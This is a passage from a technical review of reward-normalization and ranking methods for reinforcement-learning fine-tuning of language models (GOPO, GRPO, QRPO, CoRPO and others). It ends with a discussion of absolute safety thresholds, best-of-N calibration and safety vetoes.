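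In the reported IFEval results for the 1.7B model, GOPO reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints. IFEval tests instruction following with requirements that a program can check, such as not using commas.

The judged differences are modest but mostly favour GOPO. The confidence intervals come from repeatedly sampling responses from the trained models, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

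### Would a larger learning rate do the same?

Choi and colleagues report a single learning rate, 0.000001, for both methods. Since GOPO's advantages are larger, some of its speed could come from a larger effective learning rate.

If step size were the whole explanation, GOPO would follow GRPO's reward curve 1.31 times as fast and reach GRPO's final reward after 76% of the steps, whatever the curve's shape. The reported figures are 50% to 63%, which suggests that something else also contributed. However, validation rewards are noisy, so the first checkpoint to match GRPO's final reward may do so partly by luck.

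Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, complicates this calculation because it divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size. Multiplying all the advantages by 1.31 would therefore have little direct effect. But the KL penalty isn't multiplied, so it would count for about 24% less relative to the reward. To match GOPO, a developer using Adam would have to weaken GRPO's KL penalty, because changing the learning rate wouldn't be enough.

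None of the runs matched the two methods' update size or KL divergence. Choi and colleagues set a KL budget based on 500 steps with the 1.7B model and stopped training the larger models when GOPO reached it. They compared the methods at equal numbers of steps, when GOPO had probably moved further from the reference model. A method that moves further is likely to earn more reward early in training, even if it gains no more reward per unit of divergence.

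The reward model used in training also graded the results, so the reward curves can't show whether ranking helps by ignoring that model's errors. Any advantage on those scores has to come from how the policy trains. In the simplified model, z-scores raise the scores at least as fast as ranks do when the updates are the same size. Ranking could still help in real models, because they share parameters across prompts and clipping affects the two methods differently. A good test would divide GOPO's advantages by 1.31, tune the learning rate for both methods and plot reward against KL divergence. If GOPO still reached higher reward at the same KL divergence, the difference would be due to the ranking itself.

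Choi and colleagues also argue that ranking makes training more robust with large groups. They assume that no response's gradient is longer than a constant C and show that GOPO's update is never longer than 2C. For GRPO they prove only an upper limit that grows with the square root of log G, where G is the group size, and they conclude that its updates tend to grow as G increases.

This doesn't follow, because an upper limit can grow without the update growing. The paper's lemma also gives a tighter limit. GRPO's squared advantages average 1, so the absolute advantages average at most 1, and the update can't be longer than C for any group size. The same argument gives GOPO a limit of 1.14C in groups of eight. A response in a larger group can get a more extreme z-score, up to √(G − 1) in a group of G, but its gradient is averaged with those of more responses.

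### What QRPO's experiments test

QRPO's results are further evidence for rank-based rewards, but they concern final performance, not learning speed. Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three methods that learn from pairs of responses. DPO and SimPO use only the information about which response scored higher. REBEL also uses the size of the gap, by fitting the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios to the difference between their scores. For the chat comparison, they trained 225 models with each method and selected the best on validation data.

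The coding experiment used LeetCode problems. The chat figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, for two models and two datasets.

| Test | QRPO | DPO | SimPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, tests passed | 32.7% | 30.2% | 22.3% | 26.1% |
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8% | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4% | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
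| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% |

REBEL is the only one of the four methods that trains on raw score gaps, but it did worse than DPO on LeetCode and in three of the four chat tests, and the two were practically tied in the fourth. This suggests that keeping reward magnitudes is not the main advantage. QRPO replaces the raw scores with quantiles and matched or beat every other method. Unlike the other three, it also gives each response its own target, so the experiments mainly test single-response training against training on pairs. They don't isolate the effect of ranking, which would require a version of QRPO trained on raw scores. That version isn't practical, because Matrenok and colleagues calculate that estimating the normalizing constant reliably would take about 10^40 samples per prompt if scores are Gaussian and β is 0.1.

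QRPO's results suggest that fine distinctions in reward matter little in some settings. On Magpie-Air, where the responses came from a model stronger than those being trained, QRPO used a single reference response per prompt, so its quantiles were all 0 or 1. It still produced the best Llama result. Imitating the highest-scoring responses gave a win rate of only 23.0%, so even this coarse reward was useful. When the responses came from the reference model itself, performance improved as more reference responses made the quantiles more precise.

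### Outliers and changing scales

Ranking helps most when errors make a few scores extreme. Suppose seven responses score 1 through 7, and a glitch gives an eighth response 100. The glitch inflates the standard deviation to 31.8, so the z-scores GRPO uses for the other seven all fall between −0.47 and −0.28. The gap between the best and worst of them is only 0.19, compared with 3 if the eighth response were left out. GRPO therefore learns almost nothing from the differences among seven valid scores. GOPO uses ranks instead, which spread the same seven from 1.43 down to −2. Ranking reduces the glitch's effect but doesn't remove it, because the eighth response still gets the highest advantage.

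Scores with heavy tails, where extreme values are common, often cause this problem. When scores are Gaussian and the group is large, ranks have a correlation of 0.98 with the scores, so the first step gains only about 2% less than with z-scores of the same size. If a developer doesn't know whether the tails are heavy, ranking protects against the problem and sacrifices little if they aren't.

Ranks also help when the scoring scale changes unevenly during training, for instance because responses drift into a range where the reward model compresses its scores. (Z-scores already handle a shift or a uniform stretch.)

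Insensitivity to scale was a reason for using ordinal rewards well before GOPO. In *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz adapted Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each action. Their version records how often each reward level follows an action and picks the action with the highest win rate, which is the probability of getting a better level than a random alternative, with ties counted as half.

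On CartPole, a simple control task where the goal is to balance a pole on a moving cart, an ordinal version of Q-learning reached the best possible score sooner than standard Q-learning. On Acrobot, another simple task that involves swinging up a two-part pendulum, the ordinal version learned more slowly at first but was about as good after 10,000 attempts. The results were similar when neural networks estimated the values. The ordinal versions usually took longer to run, in some cases about twice as long.

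Zap and colleagues also subtracted the lowest reward from every reward and divided by 100, which preserves the order. This change doesn't affect the ordinal learner, but on Acrobot it cut the success rate of the ordinary neural-network learner from nearly 100% to about 60%. Part of this loss may have occurred because the ordinary learner kept the learning rate chosen for the original scale. Still, the ordinal learner has the practical benefit of not needing to be retuned. With the original, well-designed rewards, the ordinary learner got a faster start on Acrobot by using magnitude information that a rank transform would discard.

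### Rare successes and mastered prompts

Ranking is slow to exploit a rare excellent response. In a group of eight with one clear winner and seven roughly equal responses, z-scoring gives the winner an advantage of 2.65. GOPO gives it 2, or 1.53 when scaled to the same update size, and the rest of its update sorts the other seven. At equal update size, the first step in the simplified model gains 58% as much as with z-scores.

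Ranking slows learning more as the group grows. With one excellent response among 64, that response's z-score is 7.94, and ranks scaled to the same overall size as the z-scores gain only 21% as much. Developers often draw many samples to find such responses, so ranking loses the most when finding one is most valuable. If the high score is an error, however, ranking protects the model by limiting the score's influence.

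Z-scores and ranks can also waste training effort on prompts the model has already mastered. Suppose the model answers 90 of 100 prompts well, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each prompt's scores, while the other 10 prompts have a standard deviation of 1. If training weight is measured by squared advantages, z-scores and ranks both put 90% of it on the mastered prompts, where there is almost nothing left to gain. Centred scores would put about 0.1% on them.

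With GRPO and pass/fail rewards, updates on a prompt stop once the model has mastered it, because fully tied groups get zero advantages. *RePO* (2025) lists these zero advantages as a limitation, since tasks that are too easy or too hard then provide no training signal. For mastered prompts they are useful, because there is nothing left to learn. With continuous scores, the updates continue at full size, and a developer who wants to stop them has to check the raw scores to find the mastered prompts.

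## Prompts where every response is bad or every response is good

Ranks don't show how good the responses are in absolute terms, so prompts the model has mastered keep receiving full-sized updates, as do prompts it can't answer acceptably. On prompt C, all four responses are unacceptable, but GOPO gives the best one, which scores −2, an advantage of 2. On prompt D, all four responses are good, and the best one, which scores 5, gets the same advantage. The worst response to each prompt gets an advantage of −2, even though C's scores −5 and D's scores an acceptable 2.

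In a group of eight, GOPO always gives four responses a positive advantage. If all eight fail, training promotes four failures. If two pass and six fail, it promotes both passes and two failures, provided that every failure scores below every pass. Under the same condition, for a model that passes 20% of the time, failures with positive advantages make up about 30% of all its responses.

Centring and z-scores also treat C and D alike, although they can produce anywhere from one to seven positive advantages in a group of eight. The reference quantile doesn't distinguish them either, because the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread uniformly from 0 to 1 on every prompt. With β = 0.1, 90% of the output of QRPO's optimal model comes from the top 23% of the reference model's responses, even if all of those are unacceptable.

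### The argument against promoting failures

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, argue that a failed response should never get a positive advantage. They criticize GRPO for using the group mean as its baseline, the number that it subtracts from each score. When most responses fail, the mean is so low that a failure can beat it. Their remedy puts a floor under the baseline:

baseline = max(acceptability threshold, group mean)

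With a threshold of 0, the baseline on C rises from −3.5 to 0, and the advantages become −2, −3, −4 and −5. On D, the group mean of 3.5 is above the threshold, so the advantages stay at 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The method distinguishes C from D, but it still gives negative advantages to two of D's good responses. Garg and colleagues intend this so that good responses keep competing with one another.

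They tested the idea on verifiers, models that judge other models' answers. A verifier reads a question and two candidate answers, one correct and one incorrect, and rates each at −2, −1, 1 or 2. Its reward depends on how far it rates the correct answer above the incorrect one:

| Lead of the correct answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.5 |
| 0 to −2 | −1 |
| −3 or −4 | −2 |

In one of their examples, the verifier rated the correct answer −1 and the incorrect one 1, and received a reward of −1. Because the group's average reward was −1.125, GRPO gave this wrong verdict an advantage of 0.125, while CoRPO gave it −1. In a batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of responses had failed but still had positive advantages.

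Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on either coding or maths questions and tested it on both. The table gives the average accuracy over 16 attempts, and in brackets the share of questions with at least one correct attempt.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% (87.8%) | 65.5% (87.2%) |
| Coding | Maths | 60.2% (88.8%) | 61.7% (90.1%) |
| Maths | Maths | 63.0% (89.3%) | 61.5% (88.4%) |
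| Maths | Coding | 47.0% (83.4%) | 47.2% (83.9%) |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the subject it trained on and slightly better on the other. All the differences are 1.6 points or less and have no error bars, so this is weak evidence for better generalization.

### Why promoting the less bad answer can be correct

An advantage's sign doesn't settle whether a response becomes more likely. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, restate the standard proof that a baseline b leaves the expected update unchanged if it doesn't depend on the response. Subtracting b from every score changes the expected update by

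−b × sum over y of π(y) × ∇ log π(y) = −b × ∇(sum over y of π(y)) = −b × ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so pushing every response down by the same amount can't lower them all.

Prompt C shows this in the simplified model with one logit per response, if the four responses are equally likely and the group contains each of them once. Under CoRPO, the response at −2 has a negative advantage, which lowers its logit by 0.375 per unit of learning rate. The other three responses have more negative advantages, and their updates raise the same logit by 0.75. The net change is +0.375, so CoRPO promotes the least bad answer exactly as strongly as centring does with advantages of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5.

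This result extends to random groups, with a small correction. The group mean isn't quite independent of a response, because it includes that response's own score. Raising one score by 1 raises the mean by 1/G, and raises CoRPO's baseline by at most 1/G. Averaged over groups, both methods therefore act as if they were maximizing a slightly compressed reward. In groups of eight, centring keeps 7/8 of every gap between two scores and CoRPO keeps between 7/8 and all of it. Neither changes the order of two failures. (This assumes plain gradient steps and no division by the standard deviation.)

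If the scores are accurate, a developer should also want training to promote the less bad answer. A model that has to answer C does less harm with a response scored −2 than with one scored −5. Rewarding the better failure is also useful in the verifier experiments. Suppose a verifier is right with probability p. A bold verdict receives an average reward of 3p − 2 and a cautious one receives half of that, so the cautious verdict scores higher on average whenever p is below two thirds. On a question that the verifier usually gets wrong, GRPO's preference for −1 over −2 teaches it to be less confident.

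Garg and colleagues accept that GRPO's estimate is unbiased when averaged over all possible groups, but their argument concerns individual groups. They estimate that the sample mean falls below the model's true average reward about half the time, which inflates every advantage in the group. They think inflated advantages do more damage than deflated ones, because raising a response's probability makes it more likely to be sampled and reinforced again, while lowering it spreads probability over many alternatives.

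The training records fit this account. Early in training, positive advantages contributed about 0.3 times as much as negative ones to CoRPO's loss, while the two contributed about equally to GRPO's. On hard coding questions, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 87.0% in mid-training to 81.7% at the end with GRPO, but rose from 75.6% to 80.9% with CoRPO. These results support CoRPO as a way to make training more cautious, but not the claim that a positive advantage for a failure points training in the wrong direction.

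### The objective behind rank advantages

The baseline argument also answers the same criticism of ranking. GOPO's advantages run from −2 to 2, but adding 2 to all of them would make none negative and leave the expected update unchanged. Ranking does change the quantity that the update improves.

Let F be the share of the current model's responses to a prompt that score no higher than a given response. In a large group, F is close to the response's win rate within the group, so GOPO's advantage becomes

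advantage = 4(F − ½)

If ties are rare, F is the response's chance of beating a new response from the current model. The expected update therefore follows the gradient of 4 times the win rate against a copy of the current model that stays fixed during the step. Small groups make the estimate of F noisier but don't change the expected update, because the share of groupmates that a response beats equals F on average.

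This objective has a longer history in numerical optimization. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) replaces the function to be optimized with a weight that depends only on a point's quantile under the current search distribution. A common choice gives equal weight to the best fraction of points and none to the rest, whereas GOPO's weights fall linearly from 2 to −2. *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (2012) points out that the rewritten objective changes at every step because it depends on the current position of the search.

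Self-play methods, in which a language model competes against itself, have arrived at the same objective. *REBEL* (2024) describes a method by Swamy and colleagues that samples at least two responses from the current model, has a preference model compare them, and uses each response's win rate as its reward. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) estimates the win rate from five responses per prompt and reports that performance is robust to using as few as two. *S-SPPO* (2026) also averages over five. These methods can use a judge's estimated win probabilities, which keep some information about the size of the difference between responses, while GOPO uses only their order.

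A win rate against the current model does not reflect the level or spread of the scores. Suppose training moves 10 percentage points of probability from the worst of four equally likely responses to the best. With ties counted as half a win, the win rate rises from 50% to 57.5% on every prompt. The average score rises by 0.3 on C and D but by only 0.003 on the near-tied prompt B. At the next step, the improved model becomes the baseline and its win rate against itself is 50% again, so a model could win at every step and still have no acceptable answer to C.

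### Where harm can still arise

The baseline theorem describes an average over infinitely many groups, but training samples only a few. Suppose prompt C also has an acceptable fifth answer, which the model writes 1% of the time. About 92% of groups of eight answers will not contain it. In those groups, centring and ranking move probability towards the least bad failures, and the acceptable answer becomes less likely relative to them. The rare groups that contain it make up for this on average, but a short run may not include enough of them. As the failures become more likely, the acceptable answer can also be sampled less often.

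Ranks make this worse than centred scores do. They spread rewards as widely across near-identical failures as across responses that differ greatly in quality, and they give a rare acceptable answer no more reward than the best of eight failures would have received.

Promoted errors can also spread to other prompts. Suppose the least bad answer to C sounds confident and invents only one source, while the others invent several. Promoting it may strengthen confident invention on questions that the model could answer honestly. If those questions are in the training data, their own updates counteract this effect. Centred scores weight the opposing updates correctly for raising the average reward, because the gradient already accounts for shared parameters. With ranks, the update for a small improvement on C can be as strong as the updates that counteract the damage elsewhere. Prompts outside the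 training data have no updates to counteract the damage. CoRPO's slight gains on the subject it didn't train on are what we would expect if this kind of harm occurred, but they are too small to show that it does.

A developer may also need to make decisions other than how to update the model. For a prompt like C, they might draw more samples, get an answer from a stronger model or ask a person for help, while for a prompt like D they might decide to use no more compute. They may also need to decide whether a response is good enough to use at all. For all of these decisions, the training program has to compare the raw scores with a threshold before it discards them.

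### When all the rewards are equal

Pass/fail rewards produce the opposite failure, because z-scores and averaged ranks are all zero when every response to a prompt passes or every response fails. The program can at least detect such groups, and DAPO, a variant of GRPO, replaces them by sampling again until it gets both passes and failures. But a model that fails most problems can lose a large part of its training signal to these groups.

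Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, measured how often this happens. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G responses all get the same reward with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

This curve bends upwards, so a mixture of very easy and very hard problems produces more uniform groups than a set of equally difficult ones. With groups of two and an average success rate of 32.5%, 56% of groups would be uniform if all problems were equally difficult. Nie and colleagues measured 90%, because their model always failed 57.5% of the sampled problems and always solved 22.5%. In one GRPO run with groups of four, 69% of the 800 logged groups were uniform, and in about four fifths of those, every response failed. The run used four groups per step, so if groups were independent, nearly a quarter of its steps had no reward signal.

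Their remedy is to compare each reward with a fixed point instead of the group mean:

advantage = 2 × reward − 1

The "Sign" advantage is always +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. One experiment compared it with z-scores by training Qwen3.5-9B for 200 steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

| Group size | z-scores | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% (7 runs) | 73.8% (7 runs) |
| 8 | 81.7% (7 runs) | 85.8% (5 runs) |

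The untrained model scored 25.5%. At both group sizes, the worst Sign run beat the best z-score run. But Sign's results varied much more, from 64.6% to 90.1% with groups of four, compared with 26.5% to 30.6% for z-scores. The table's two rows differ in more than group size, because the runs with groups of eight also had a shorter limit on answer length and accumulated gradients over more batches.

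### How a fixed reference restores the signal

When every answer in a group fails, the reward level is the only information left. Centring subtracts that level, while a fixed reference at ½ keeps it. With the fixed reference, the update pushes down every answer in the group, and their lost probability goes to answers outside the group. The update doesn't identify the correct answer, so some of that probability goes to other wrong answers. But training pushes those down whenever they are sampled and never pushes down the correct answer, so the correct answer gains probability on average.

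Nie and colleagues make this exact. Averaged over all groups, the all-failure groups contribute

(1 − p)^(G−1) × ∇p

to the update, where ∇p is the direction that raises the success rate fastest. The same direction raises the chance that at least one of G attempts succeeds.

This is consistent with the baseline theorem, under which centring should lose nothing, because centring moves the signal to other groups. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, with groups of four, Sign's expected update is 2∇p, and 43% of it comes from the 81% of groups that contain only failures. Centring the same +1 and −1 rewards gives 1.5∇p, all of it from the 19% of groups that contain both a pass and a failure. The average direction is the same and the average size is a quarter smaller, but a run with few groups depends heavily on which ones it draws.

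The difference in average update size can't explain a 45-point gap. Nie and colleagues calculate expected updates of 2.0∇p for Sign and 1.43∇p for z-scores at p = 25%. A third method, which gives uniform groups a quarter of Sign's signal, has an expected update of only 1.02∇p, yet it reached 45.9%, compared with 28.4% for z-scores. They conclude that the number of groups contributing a signal matters more than the average size of the update.

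But part of the gap may have little to do with mathematical ability. In a separate test on 200 GSM8K questions, with random sampling and answers of up to 512 tokens, the untrained model got 81.4% right, one model trained with z-scores got 85.3%, and one trained with Sign got 93.2%. The main test took the model's single most likely answer and looked for the result after a particular marker. If the untrained model could already solve most of the problems, much of what it learned from Sign may have been to end its answers in the format the grader could read. Sign's lead over z-scores in the separate test is about 8 points, which is still substantial but comes from a single model for each method.

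The results on other models and problems are mixed. With Sign, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 70.4% to 81.7% on GSM8K, but Nie and colleagues didn't also train it with z-scores. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed at 17.4%. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, the models trained with groups of eight averaged 29.3% with Sign and 32.3% with z-scores. Each average covers only three runs, and the Sign runs ranged from 21.4% to 43.4%. A fixed reference also can't help when the model has no chance of success, because ∇p is then zero and making some failures less likely only moves probability to other failures.

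### Groups that all succeed

Sign treats success and failure symmetrically, so it gives every response in an all-pass group an advantage of +1. In theory, this again raises the success rate on average, by p^(G−1) × ∇p. But once a model almost always succeeds, its success rate can't rise much further, and the update mostly reinforces whichever correct answers the group happens to contain.

In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of using about 4,300 maths problems that a Qwen3 model had solved in all eight of its attempts. They trained on those problems alone and averaged the results over eight benchmarks.

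| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Two zero rewards added | 29.15 | 32.90 |
| Three zero rewards added | 30.70 | 35.87 |
| Reward model score added | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| Two deliberately wrong answers | 31.53 | 41.22 |

Zero-padding, as Yang and colleagues call it, works much like a fixed reference. It adds a few imaginary failures, each with a reward of zero, before computing z-scores, so every correct answer gets the same positive advantage. With eight correct answers, that advantage is 0.47 if two zeros are added and 0.58 if three are. Zero-padding helped the smaller model, but on the larger one all five versions they tried did worse than GRPO, and three did worse than no training.

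The most successful method had the model write wrong solutions and put two of them in each group of eight. This improved on GRPO's averages by 9.0% for the smaller model and 6.4% for the larger one, or about 2.5 points each. The content of the wrong solutions mattered. When Yang and colleagues instead replaced only the final answer in correct solutions, the rewards varied just as much, but the averages fell to 27.70 and 33.38, below GRPO, because training penalized correct reasoning for the false answer. The figures have no error bars, but the larger model's average was more than 5 points below GRPO's.

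These results favour CoRPO, which treats all-failure and all-pass groups differently, over Sign, which treats them equally. If a pass earns +1, a failure earns −1 and the threshold is 0, CoRPO gives −1 to every response in an all-failure group, as Sign does. In an all-pass group, CoRPO uses the group mean as its baseline, so every advantage is zero. The model therefore still gets a training signal from prompts it fails, and training doesn't reinforce arbitrary correct answers.

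The reward model result shows that comparing good answers can still be useful. Adding a reward model's score separates correct solutions that would otherwise tie, and this method came second on the larger model. Other scores were less reliable, and rewarding solutions for differing from the rest of their group lowered both averages, to 27.97 and 35.11.

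## Safety thresholds and the need for an absolute score

Comparing good answers can make them better, but it can't establish that they are good enough to use. Developers need an absolute score for that, because safety rules usually set a threshold, such as "use a response only if its score exceeds t" or "keep average harm below d".

### Why ranks can't replace a threshold

If t is 0, the first rule accepts every response to prompt D and no response to prompt C. Each of D's scores is 7 higher than the corresponding score for C, so the two prompts have the same ranks. A rule that uses only ranks must make the same decisions for both prompts, so it makes a mistake on at least one of them. This problem arises for every t, since adding a large enough constant raises any group of scores above t without changing their order.

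The second rule, a limit on the average harm rank, also fails. In a group of four, the average rank is always 2.5, however harmful the responses are, so either every model meets the limit or none does.

Ranking against a fixed reference model helps only partly. A developer could require the average quantile for harm to stay below 0.5, but a new model can meet that threshold just by doing better than the reference, which may itself be dangerous.

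A developer could also rank the responses to all prompts in one list. This would preserve a threshold, since C's responses would come below D's. But it works only if a score means the same thing on every prompt, and comparison data doesn't determine where zero falls on each prompt's scale.

### The best of N bad responses

The problem is easiest to see in best-of-N sampling. If each response is acceptable with probability p, all N are unacceptable with probability (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.02, that probability is 0.85 for N = 8 and 0.52 for N = 32. A developer would need 149 samples for a 95% chance of at least one acceptable response.

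A selector that only ranks responses always returns one, even when none is acceptable, so with eight samples it returns an unacceptable response at least 85% of the time. With an absolute score, the program could detect that no response passed and then refuse or hand the question to a person.

### Letting annotators reject every response

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, obtain an absolute score by changing what annotators may choose. Besides picking the best response, an annotator can reject all of them. Rho and Lee call this the outside option, a term from economic models of choice, and fix its score at 0. For J responses with scores R₁ to R_J,

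chance of choosing response i = exp(Rᵢ) ÷ (1 + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R_J))

The 1 in the denominator stands for the outside option, because exp(0) = 1. Suppose two responses score 1 and −1. Annotators reject both 24% of the time. If both scores drop by 2, the rejection rate rises to 71%, although annotators still choose the first response 7.4 times as often as the second. Bradley–Terry comparisons would look the same in both cases, but the rejection rate depends on the absolute level of the scores and so fixes their zero point.

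Rho and Lee treat a response as acceptable if its score is positive, which means that annotators choose it more often than they reject everything. This is a low threshold for safety, because almost half of annotators would reject a response that scores just above 0 if it were offered on its own. For 99% of them to accept it, the score has to reach log(99), or about 4.6.

The zero point also depends on the prompt. Rho and Lee expect annotators to tolerate small errors in a creative task that they would reject in a factual one. This is sensible for general quality, but a developer with a fixed safety standard would have to write that standard into the annotators' instructions.

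Rebalancing the data can move the zero. Suppose annotators reject both responses 60% of the time and choose each response 20% of the time, and a developer resamples the data so that all three outcomes are equally common. By Rho and Lee's formula, every score then rises by log(3), or 1.1, so a response that deserves −1 gets 0.1 and passes. Resampling of this kind is harmless for ranking, since it shifts all the responses equally. (An earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, also had a label for pairs in which neither response was valid, but Rho and Lee note that its developers dropped those examples before training.)

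Another way to get a zero point is to include a refusal among the responses. If a refusal with a score of 0 is added to the four responses for each example prompt, it ranks first on C and last on D. GOPO would give it an advantage of 2 on C and −2 on D, so ranks now separate the two prompts. They show which side of the line a response is on, but still not how far it is from the line.

This works only if the reward model can tell when refusing is better. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, built comparisons to teach this. They gave language models legal questions with ten retrieved passages, and in half the cases removed the passage containing the answer and related passages from the same part of the source. In those cases, they labelled abstaining as better than any attempt at an answer. Before training, most models they tested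 did only slightly better than chance on an existing general benchmark for such judgements. Training on comparisons from that benchmark helped, most of all with refusals. On the legal data, the results depended heavily on balancing the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses.

### Why the threshold has to rise with N

An absolute score alone doesn't make best-of-N safe, because picking the highest score also favors errors that raise the score. Suppose every response to a prompt has a true score of −1, and the reward model adds an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single response scores above 0 only 2.3% of the time, but the best of eight does so 17% of the time and the best of 32 does so 52%. To keep the rate at 2.3%, the threshold has to rise from 0 to 0.38 for N = 8 and 0.59 for N = 32.

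Rho and Lee prove that false acceptances become more likely as N grows when acceptable responses are rare enough. A false acceptance occurs when the selected response scores above the threshold but is unacceptable. If the number of good candidates stays fixed, adding a bad one can replace a good winner or a lower-scoring bad winner, but it can't make a good candidate replace a bad winner.

Their remedy is to raise the threshold to the value τ at which

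F(τ)^N = F(0)

where F(s) is the share of responses to hard prompts that score no higher than s. This keeps the chance that any of N responses passes equal to the chance that a single response scores above 0. In their experiment, τ was 0.260 for N = 4, 0.599 for N = 16 and 0.748 for N = 32.

The search for hard prompts applied a statistical test to 150 sampled responses for each of 500 prompts. With the settings used, a prompt counts as hard only if at most one of its 150 responses scores above 0. The weakness is that these scores come from the same reward model that is being calibrated. If the model badly overrates the responses to a prompt, that prompt looks easy and is left out of the calibration, even though a strict threshold matters most for such prompts.

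### The film-review experiment

Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews. They trained Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model, to write positive reviews, and counted a text as acceptable if a sentiment classifier rated it more positive than negative. Simulated annotators supplied the training labels by adding random noise to the classifier's scores and to the outside option's score of 0, then choosing the option with the highest result.

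As the number of sampled responses, N, rose from 1 to 32, the average true reward increased, but false acceptances also rose, from 104 to 210. The calibrated version samples 16 responses and stops if the best one scores above 0.599. Otherwise, it samples 16 more and requires a score of 0.748. This cut false acceptances to 63.

Rho and Lee give the number of test prompts as 1,000, but their reported counts add up to 2,000. Those counts also show what a selector with no threshold would have released:

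| Rule, with up to 32 samples | Unacceptable released | Acceptable released | Acceptable withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always return the top response | 387 | 1,613 | 0 |
| Return it if it scores above 0 | 210 | 1,539 | 74 |
| Calibrated thresholds | 63 | 1,053 | 548 |

Having a zero point prevented the release of 177 bad responses but also withheld 74 good ones. Raising the threshold stopped roughly another 147 bad responses but withheld 474 more good ones, about three for each bad one stopped. The improvement came from the stricter thresholds rather than from sampling in two batches, since two batches with a threshold of 0 led to 225 false acceptances.

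Rho and Lee describe the loss as negligible because the average true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. That average probably includes the withheld responses, since leaving them out should have raised it. Withholding a third of the acceptable answers is a large loss for film reviews, though it might be justified for medical advice.

The calibration also transferred imperfectly to the full test. By design, fewer than 0.7% of searches on the hard prompts should end in an acceptance. In the test, 15.8% of the unacceptable final choices passed, because many of those prompts didn't meet Rho and Lee's definition of hard.

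Sentiment is a much simpler property than safety, and the simulated annotators followed exactly the choice model that the reward model assumes. The experiment supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show that real annotators reject harmful text consistently enough for the zero point to be reliable.

### When style pays for safety

Developers often want several qualities at once and add up a score for each. If they rank each quality first, the sum can favour a dangerous response. Suppose four responses to one prompt have these scores, and a safety score below 0 means that a response is unsafe:

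| Response | Safety | Style | Safety advantage | Style advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3.0 | 0.70 | 2.00 | −0.67 | 1.33 |
| X | −4.0 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| Y | −4.5 | 0.71 | −0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Z | −5.0 | 0.69 | −2.00 | −2.00 | −4.00 |

The advantages follow GOPO's formula, so one place is worth 1.33 in either ranking, and a one-place lead in style offsets a one-place deficit in safety. W, the only safe response, ranks one place above X in safety but two places below it in style. X therefore gets the highest total, even though its style reward is only 0.02 higher than W's and its safety reward is 7 lower.

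Adding z-scores puts W first, with 1.27 to X's 0.92, because z-scores keep the wide gap between W's safety score and the others'. But if W and Z swapped style scores, adding z-scores would also put X first, by 0.92 to 0.38. Both methods exaggerate trivial style differences, and ranking also shrinks the safety gap.

Weighting safety more heavily doesn't solve this. Doubling the weight only makes W and X tie. For a one-place lead in safety to outweigh any lead in style, the weight must exceed G − 1 in a group of G responses, or 7 in a group of eight. At that weight, a safety score of 3.00 beats 2.99 whatever the style, so style matters only when two responses tie on safety. No fixed weight on ranks works both for safety gaps that cross the line between safe and unsafe and for those that don't, because ranks don't show which gaps cross it.

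### Checking safety before ranking

The simplest alternative is to check raw safety first and rank only on other qualities. In the example, X, Y and Z would fail the check, so W would win regardless of style.

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a version of this to train a model that talks to simulated dementia patients. They rank ten dialogues on three overall qualities, such as progress with the care task, and rank each turn on whether it reduced the patient's distress and resistance. Each of the five rankings contributes between −1 and 1, so the total lies between −5 and 5. A separate judge flags serious violations, such as endorsing something unsafe. Every turn of a flagged dialogue gets −16 instead of its total, so high ranks cannot offset a violation.

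They tested the parts separately. The starting point converts each reward to z-scores before adding them up.

| Method | Care quality | Dialogues with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| z-scores | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| Ranks | 0.77 | 7.4% |
| z-scores and veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| Ranks and veto | 0.76 | 2.4% |
| Ranks and turn rewards | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| Ranks, turn rewards and veto | 0.82 | 2.1% |

Ranking improved care quality but hardly changed the violation rate, while the veto cut violations by more than half in every combination. This pattern suggests that ranking and a safety threshold can work together if safety is kept out of the ranking, although the table has no error bars and language models judged both quality and safety.

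A yes/no veto discards how serious a violation is, so a minor violation and a life-threatening one both get −16. Song and colleagues also rank clean dialogues against flagged ones, so a safe dialogue can get a negative advantage for being less effective than dialogues that broke the rules. Ranking clean dialogues only against each other would avoid that.

### Cost models with a fixed zero

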